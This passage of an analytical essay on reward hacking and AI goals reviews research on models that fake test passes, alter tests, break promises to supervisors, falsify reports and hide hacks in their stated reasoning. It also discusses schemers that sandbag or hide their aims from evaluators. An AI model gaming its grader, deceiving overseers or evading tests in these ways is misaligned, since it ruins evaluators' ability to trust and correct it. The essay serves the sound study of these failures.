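This gap shows that the reward was a poor measure of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the reward caused the wrong answers. A wrong answer in the right format received the same reward as a correct one, so the reward favored neither. Many of the errors may have come from a lack of skill that the reward did not correct. The ratios also depend on each quantity's starting value. A reward that begins at 0.2 can grow to 4.7 times its starting value without reaching 1, while an accuracy that begins at 50 percent can at most double.

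Their other experiments give better evidence of exploitation. The models had to either answer a question about an image or refuse it as risky. One reward strongly favored refusing, whatever the image showed. Under this reward, a larger AI model judging the results classified 42.6 percent of the smallest model's replies as reward hacking. Under a reward that also compared replies with reference answers, it classified 25.5 percent that way. For a model sixteen times the size of the smallest, the figures were 18.3 and 11.9 percent. Greater ability and a better reward each reduced reward hacking, but neither eliminated it.

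Yao and colleagues also wanted to separate the failures that training produced from those the model already had. They looked only at questions on which the model earned more reward after training than before, and measured how often the new reply was a hack. In several settings this rate was higher than the rate over all questions, and they conclude that training created failures. This is likely, but the measure doesn't check whether the model's earlier reply to the same question was also bad. If it was, training might only have raised the reward for an existing failure. Counting the questions on which a good reply turned into a bad one would show whether training created new failures.

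They also tested a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. The optimum is clearly to use the phrase every time. Yet with models of the same size, the rate of hacking depended on the training method. For the smallest model, it was 67 to 68 percent with two methods but around 50 percent with GRPO. The reward was the same in each case, so a low rate of hacking doesn't prove that the reward is sound.

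### Aims that coincided in training

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

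During training, running to the end earned as much reward as going for the coin, because the two were the same behavior. In the test, running to the end earned less. The researchers distinguished this failure from a lack of skill by checking what the agents did when they failed. Agents that died or got stuck lacked the skill, while those that reached the end without the coin had played competently but headed for the wrong place.

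The diagnosis predicts that placing the coin elsewhere in some training levels will make the failure rarer, and it did. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over just the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins in the rest of the level too.

A few unusual levels might have much less effect. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way still got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, so in many of these levels the coin probably just happened to lie on the way. Suppose 2 percent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, and an agent that ran straight to the end picked it up in 55 percent of them. The agent would miss only 0.9 percent of the available reward by ignoring the coin, so training would correct the habit slowly.

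### Failures that earned less

If a failure earns less reward than an honest attempt, training should make it rarer. An intermittent failure is usually a slip, such as a missing bracket in a program, or a sign that the task is near the limit of the system's ability. It should become less common with more training or on easier versions of the task.

A lack of skill can also cause consistent failure. DeepSeek-V3, for example, miscounted the letters in DEEPSEEK in all ten attempts. A researcher who finds a consistent failure should therefore check whether the system ever produces the right behavior. If it never does, training has no correct behavior to strengthen, as when Granite kept answering mathematics problems that it should have declined.

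If the system can do better but still fails consistently, the next step is to test the version from before reward training. If that version fails in the same way at a similar rate, the failure is probably inherited from earlier training, like GPT-4's tendency to decode rare ciphers into likely sentences.

A steady failure can also be a byproduct of something the reward favored. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested the o3-mini models in situations outside programming. The version that had learned to cheat was more likely than the other to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. Programming tasks offer no obvious reward for claiming to have used a missing tool, but that behavior became more common as the cheating model trained and less common as the comparison model trained.

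Changing the grader would therefore change these failures too. A researcher who relied only on retraining might conclude that the reward had favored them directly, though they were probably byproducts of the cheating, so the researcher also has to score the failure itself.

### How the diagnosis can go wrong

A failure may earn high reward even though reward training didn't cause it. Suppose a system faked 80 percent of its solutions before reward training and still does, and that faking earns more than honest work. Comparing its behavior with the reward optimum would suggest that it learned to exploit the reward, but it had the habit before reward training began. The researcher also has to compare the rates of faking before and after reward training.

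Even an increase in a failure after further training can be misleading about its cause. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o model that had not learned to refuse harmful requests, and 7 percent of its replies were malicious or dangerous. When they trained it further on examples written by people, which contained nothing malicious to imitate, the rate in some cases rose to as much as three times that.

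Training can also reward a failure by chance. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes models that guess on questions with few possible answers, and shows accuracy rising in training while it stalls on new questions. If a model makes eight blind guesses at a question with four choices, the chance that at least one is right and earns a reward is about 90 percent. With a thousand possible answers, it is less than 1 percent. Training on multiple-choice questions may therefore strengthen some behavior that was rewarded only by luck, and the failure will look as if it had deserved the reward. Asking the same questions without the choices would show how much of the accuracy depends on them.

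The researcher may also compare the failure with the wrong alternative. In the faked-solution example, honest programs pass 40 percent of the time. Suppose the system always solves 40 percent of the tasks, never solves the rest, and can tell which are which. If the grader catches 35 percent of fakes, always faking earns 0.27 on average and always working honestly earns 0.40, so faking seems to lower the reward. But a system that works honestly on the tasks it can solve and fakes the others earns 0.56. A researcher who compared only the averages would look for an inherited habit that isn't there. For this system, faking the hard tasks earns more than working honestly on them until the grader catches 49 percent of fakes.

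As with a bird's gain curve, the researcher has to measure the grader's chance of catching a fake separately, here by submitting known fakes to it. Otherwise, the researcher may be tempted to fit the reward to the failure afterward, by choosing whatever chance explains it. Given the earlier assumptions, a 13 percent chance would perfectly explain a system that fakes half its solutions, and a chance of about 20 percent would explain one that fakes a fifth of them equally well.

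Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make a similar point in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They argue that when a score stops measuring what it is supposed to measure, the symptom alone can't identify the cause, and each explanation needs evidence of its own mechanism. Lyu and colleagues show one good way to get that evidence, which is to record a prediction before training so that it can't be adjusted to fit the result.

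### Scoring cheats in tests of ability

The diagnosis also affects how people measure what AI systems can do. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, describing models that exploited the testing software or visible test cases instead of doing the task. They caution that these examples came from particular tasks and setups, so they don't show how common the behavior is.

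METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The result can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of each length:

| Length of task | Honest successes | Faked successes | Success rate if fakes count as successes | If fakes count as failures | If testers discard fakes |
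|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 | 15 | 75% | 60% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 35 | 25 | 60% | 35% | 47% |
| 4 hours | 20 | 35 | 55% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 10 | 40 | 50% | 10% | 17% |

The time horizon is 8 hours if fakes count as successes, somewhat over an hour if they count as failures, and a little under two hours if the testers discard them.

Counting fakes as successes measures how often the model satisfies the grader, which helps find weaknesses in the grader but gives little information about skill. Counting them as failures is right if the model fakes only the tasks it can't do. But if faking is more likely to succeed than honest work, the model may also be faking tasks it could have solved, in which case its true horizon is longer than this count suggests. Discarding fakes assumes that the model would have solved the faked tasks as often as the others, which is unlikely if it mostly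 fakes the hard ones. Testers could close the loophole and rerun the faked tasks to see how many the model can solve.

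## What a match with the reward optimum says about an AI system's goals

A researcher who has made these checks may know that a system fakes its solutions to hard programming tasks because faking earned more reward in training. That explains where the behavior came from, but not what the system will do when the grader changes or when nobody is grading. Its behavior in those cases depends on what it aims at. A system aims at an outcome if it adjusts its behavior as circumstances change in ways that keep producing that outcome. This definition implies nothing about feelings.

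### Four systems that would behave alike

Optimality models in biology leave a similar question open. A bird that leaves each patch after a fixed time without finding food can stay for close to the optimal time in its usual habitat, even if it never estimates its average rate of gain. A biologist who found that match would have good evidence that selection favored efficient feeding, but would have to change the habitat to discover that the bird was following a rule of thumb.

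At least four kinds of system could fake hard programming tasks by altering the tests:

- One aims at reward. It works out what the grader will accept and supplies that.
- Another aims at making tests pass, which always brought reward in training.
- Another performs well for the sake of a later end, such as gaining enough trust to get more power.
- The last has no overall aim, only a bundle of habits, such as editing the test file whenever a program fails.

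All four could match the reward optimum equally well. The table shows what each should do in three new situations.

| System | Learns that the grader now rewards only honest work | Can't edit the test file, but could fake a pass in a new way | Can give up reward to gain lasting access to more computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at reward | Stops faking | Finds the new way | Declines |
| Aims at passing tests | Keeps faking | Finds the new way | Declines |
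| Has a later end | Stops faking | Finds the new way | May accept |
| Bundle of habits | Keeps faking | Tries to edit the file | Carries on as usual |

No single column separates all four, so a researcher would need several tests. Real systems may also be mixtures, which would blur the pattern.

### Does training for reward produce systems that aim at reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training a system with reward usually doesn't make it aim at reward. Reward strengthens whatever processing led up to it, which need not concern reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is responding to trash and cans as it works, so training strengthens its ways of finding and moving trash. If the robot later learns about the button, it will never have been rewarded for trying to get the button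 pressed. A robot that aims to clear trash would even have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

Turner argues that training that selects for high reward need not produce a system that seeks reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors going to red objects as much as it favors seeking reward. Evolution likewise selected for fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. A male dung fly stays on a female for about as long as would maximize his offspring, but nobody supposes he is trying to have descendants.

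This refutes the claim that reward-seeking follows from the definition of reward training. It doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely, and the comparison with evolution is weaker for language models than for robots. The dung fly's ancestors had no concept of fitness for selection to strengthen. But a language model is pretrained on text about graders, tests and rewards before its reward training begins, so some of its early attempts may include reasoning about what the grader will check. Turner acknowledged that he had not analyzed how pretraining on text would change the argument.

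Turner also conceded that broad training might favor reasoning about reward, since the same reasoning can help with both mazes and sonnets, while only the task itself reinforces the skills specific to it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) go further in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, arguing that because tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments, more training should make models more likely to discover the strategy and rely on it.

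This argument depends on how much of what a model learns on one kind of task carries over to others. In an invented example, a model reasons about its grader in 1 attempt in 10,000, and each round of training in which this raises its reward multiplies the odds of such reasoning by 1.01. Training covers 100 kinds of task, with 10 rounds on each. If learning carries over fully, the odds grow by a factor of about 21,000, and the model ends up reasoning about its grader in roughly two-thirds of attempts. If nothing carries over, the odds on each kind of task grow by only about 10 percent, and the reasoning stays rare.

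The argument also assumes that thinking about the grader earns more reward than doing what the user asks, which is an equally general strategy. When the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, thinking about the grader takes extra time and gains nothing, so any advantage must come from tasks where the grader rewards something else. Broad training with flawed graders should therefore produce more reward-seeking than equally broad training with good ones.

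### What good performance in training leaves open

Even if training found the highest-scoring behavior, the researcher would not know which aim produced it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, explains why with the example of an agent rewarded for collecting gold coins. If coins are the only gold things in its training environment, aiming at gold in general will score as well as aiming at coins, much as running to the end of the level scored as well as aiming at the coin in CoinRun. Training harder in the same environment would not separate the two aims, but adding gold cupcakes that are easier to reach than the coins would.

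An agent that aims at coins is harder to tell from one that aims at reward, because coins and reward go together wherever the scoring works as intended. But an agent that can interfere with the scoring, for instance by editing its own total, can get reward without collecting coins, which is useful only if it aims at reward.

Carlsmith thinks the most worrying case is "scheming", in which a system performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Such a system might behave well in any test it recognized, because it expected its developers to retrain it if they discovered its aims. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes a trap, which tricks the system into revealing its aims, from an "honest test", which makes revealing them the system's best option. In one honest test, researchers give a system credible evidence that they will reward dishonesty on this occasion,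 and then reward the system if it is dishonest. A system that aims only at reward on the current task should be dishonest in this test.

A schemer might refuse the offer if accepting would lose it the researchers' trust. For example, it might get 10 units of whatever it values by accepting, but expect that keeping their trust would give it a 1 in 20 chance of 1,000 units later. That chance is worth 50 units on average, so it would do better to refuse. Refusal is thus fairly good evidence against reward-seeking, but it doesn't distinguish an honest system from a patient schemer. The researchers also may not know what to offer a schemer, because they don't know what it values.

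A schemer may still reveal itself by giving up reward. Carlsmith suggests that it might deliberately do badly on some tasks, such as a test of dangerous abilities or a search for security flaws, while a system that aimed only at reward would do its best wherever researchers could check and reward the result. Researchers might therefore look for tasks on which a system falls short of the reward optimum despite having the skill to reach it. But a system can also fall short simply because it explored too little, as the Granite model did.

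These are arguments rather than findings. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for sufficiently advanced, goal-directed systems trained by standard methods, but he called this a gut estimate and knew of no naturally arising case. Training could also work against scheming, because the extra planning it requires might lower a system's reward.

### Changing what a model has learned about its grader

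Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the situation in the table's first column. They changed what a model had learned about its grader and measured whether its behavior changed to match.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly, because a model may disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. One model favored users over the grader, reasoning that graders would reward this. The researchers instead trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, that describe what the grader rewards. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so a model can't copy the behavior from them.

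Teaching a model one party's preference at a time also proved misleading. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership must want that style too. The researchers therefore taught each model that two parties had conflicting preferences. One copy learned that the grader wants lists built with a compact one-line expression and that users want a longer loop, while a second copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader's preference, the grader's preference influences the model's behavior more than the users' preference does.

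Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. In the copy trained to please the grader, reversing the preferences of grader and users changed the share of programs using the compact style by 81 percentage points. The method identified the right target for this copy and the leadership copy on all four sets of coding tasks. The copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, which is plausible because the original model already favored the grader. Even so, the result makes the method less dependable for detecting loyalty to users.

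They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies saved at successive stages of training. The training run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's style preferences more closely. When the documents concerned conflicts between users and leadership, or between either of them and European law, their effect changed comparatively little during training. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, those effects should have grown as well.

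The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
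| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded finishing, and the late checkpoint's were about 68 times as high. A fixed habit of finishing tasks or a firm commitment to keeping promises would give similar rates whatever the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint also favored the grader over OpenAI's leadership, regardless of which of them wanted honesty. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, in which a model was under pressure to falsify a report.

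The early checkpoint broke its promise much more often before it read any documents, and its rate fell in both versions. The researchers suspect the documents drew attention to honesty in general. The comparison between versions is therefore more reliable than any single percentage. The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and the rise with training was weaker on two of the four main sets of coding tasks.

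Reward hacking seems to make models more sensitive to the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to alter the tests. Reversing the grader preferences described in the documents shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's use of the compact style by an average of 33 percentage points in the direction the grader favored. The shift was 86 points for the version that altered tests. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version that altered tests. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so a narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain the increases.

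These results are evidence against the bundle-of-habits explanation, but they don't distinguish a system that aims at reward from one that performs well to achieve a later goal. Both should follow the grader while it has power over them, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both. The results also don't refute Turner, who defines a "reward optimizer" more strictly, as a system that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The promise experiment didn't offer that choice, because breaking the promise also finished the task.

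Another of the researchers' examples comes closer. A user asked for an odd number, a note visible to the model indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late o3 checkpoint gave an even number. But the researchers picked that example for illustration. Across their tests of this kind, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader often but not reliably, in 39 to 42 percent of attempts. METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face that July seemed to be mainly trying to find out how their test was scored.

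Researchers can also look inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the internal activity of its Claude Fable 5 model differs between environments that are easier and harder to hack, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward. This suggests that some of its performance in training depended on processing information about the grader, but leaves open whether reward was the model's final aim.

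### Telling a model that a hack is allowed

Researchers can also change what a model is told during training. Højmark and colleagues cite studies in which models that learned to hack their rewards then behaved worse in other situations, as OpenAI's o3-mini did after learning to cheat on programming tasks. They also cite three 2025 studies of a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, which permits the hack in the training instructions. Editing the tests in a programming task, for example, then earns the same reward but no longer goes against what the user asked. Models trained this way behave better elsewhere than models that learned the same hack without permission, although later work found that the method can still lead to undesirable behavior.

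If the grader accepts altered tests, altering them is the reward optimum whether or not the instructions permit it. Two systems could match that optimum equally well and then behave differently on other tasks.

A model can learn a hack even when its instructions forbid it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models on programming problems with a grader that had known loopholes. They described the loopholes to the models and tested five sets of instructions, which ranged from asking the models to use the loopholes to forbidding it. Prohibitions made hacking start later and happen less, but all four models still learned it. A model that aimed above all to follow instructions would have stopped. The results fit a model that aims at reward, one that aims to pass tests, or one with a habit that training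 strengthened.

The models' written reasoning didn't clearly show what their goals were either. When instructions discouraged hacking, the models often left the hack out of their reasoning or presented it as legitimate. One model could recognize the tricks as hacks when asked about them, but it described its own use of them as a way of preventing hacks. Researchers who rely on a model's explanation of its behavior could easily mistake its goal.

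Instructions can also mislead researchers. In the Countdown-Code experiment, the instructions included a sentence about rewriting the checking function. The two models may have taken it as permission, or it may have triggered a habit. A researcher could replace that sentence with one saying that rewriting is possible but forbidden. If the models kept rewriting the function, permission would not be the reason.

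### When training stops short of the optimum

A critic could object that this reasoning relies too heavily on the reward optimum, because training often stops well short of it. A researcher might calculate that always faking hard tasks earns the most reward, then find that the system fakes only a third of them. In that case, the calculation would seem to predict only the direction in which training shifts behavior, which in biology is the weaker kind of test.

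Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how far training lets a system's behavior fall short of the best. He compares a firm with little slack, which fires anyone whose profits slip, to one with a lot, whose staff drink martinis at lunch. With little slack, training removes any aim that lowers the system's reward on its training tasks, but with a lot, a system may keep an aim only loosely connected to reward. Slack therefore widens the range of aims a system could have, so a system far from the optimum gives a researcher less information about its aims.

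But developers can rerun training with one factor changed, which can yield a number even when training is incomplete. In the earlier example, a system faked 5 percent of its solutions before reward training, and faking got more reward than honest work only if the grader caught fewer than about 28 percent of fakes. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of faking by a constant factor that depends on the difference in reward between faking and honest work. In this model, stopping early has the same effect as a smaller β in the earlier formula.

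| Chance of catching a fake | Share faked if training stops early (β = 2) | Share faked after longer training (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 93% |
| 20% | 7% | 21% |
| 28% | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 3% | 0.5% |

In the first row, the optimum is to fake every time, and the system that stopped training early is far from it. Yet both columns have the same turning point, at a catch rate of 28 percent. The turning point doesn't depend on how long training lasted, so a researcher can calculate it beforehand and check whether it appears. If faking instead began to decline at a catch rate of 10 percent, the researcher would have reason to doubt the measured rewards or the list of options.

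Short training makes the test harder. Distinguishing a rate of 7 percent from one of 5 percent would take a few thousand attempts for each grader, and each grader also needs several runs, all from the same starting model. Repeating the full training of a leading model would be very expensive, and outsiders can't do it. Comparing checkpoints is cheaper but changes many things at once, because a later checkpoint is more capable as well as more heavily trained on the reward.

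Rerunning training is therefore a good answer to the objection about the effect of reward, at least for models small enough to retrain. It is less helpful for identifying a system's aims, because any of the four systems in the first table might fake less if developers improved the grader and retrained. To tell them apart, researchers have to keep the trained system as it is and change its situation, as Højmark and colleagues tried to do. Even their method required some further training on documents, and they did not check broadly whether that training had changed the models in other ways.
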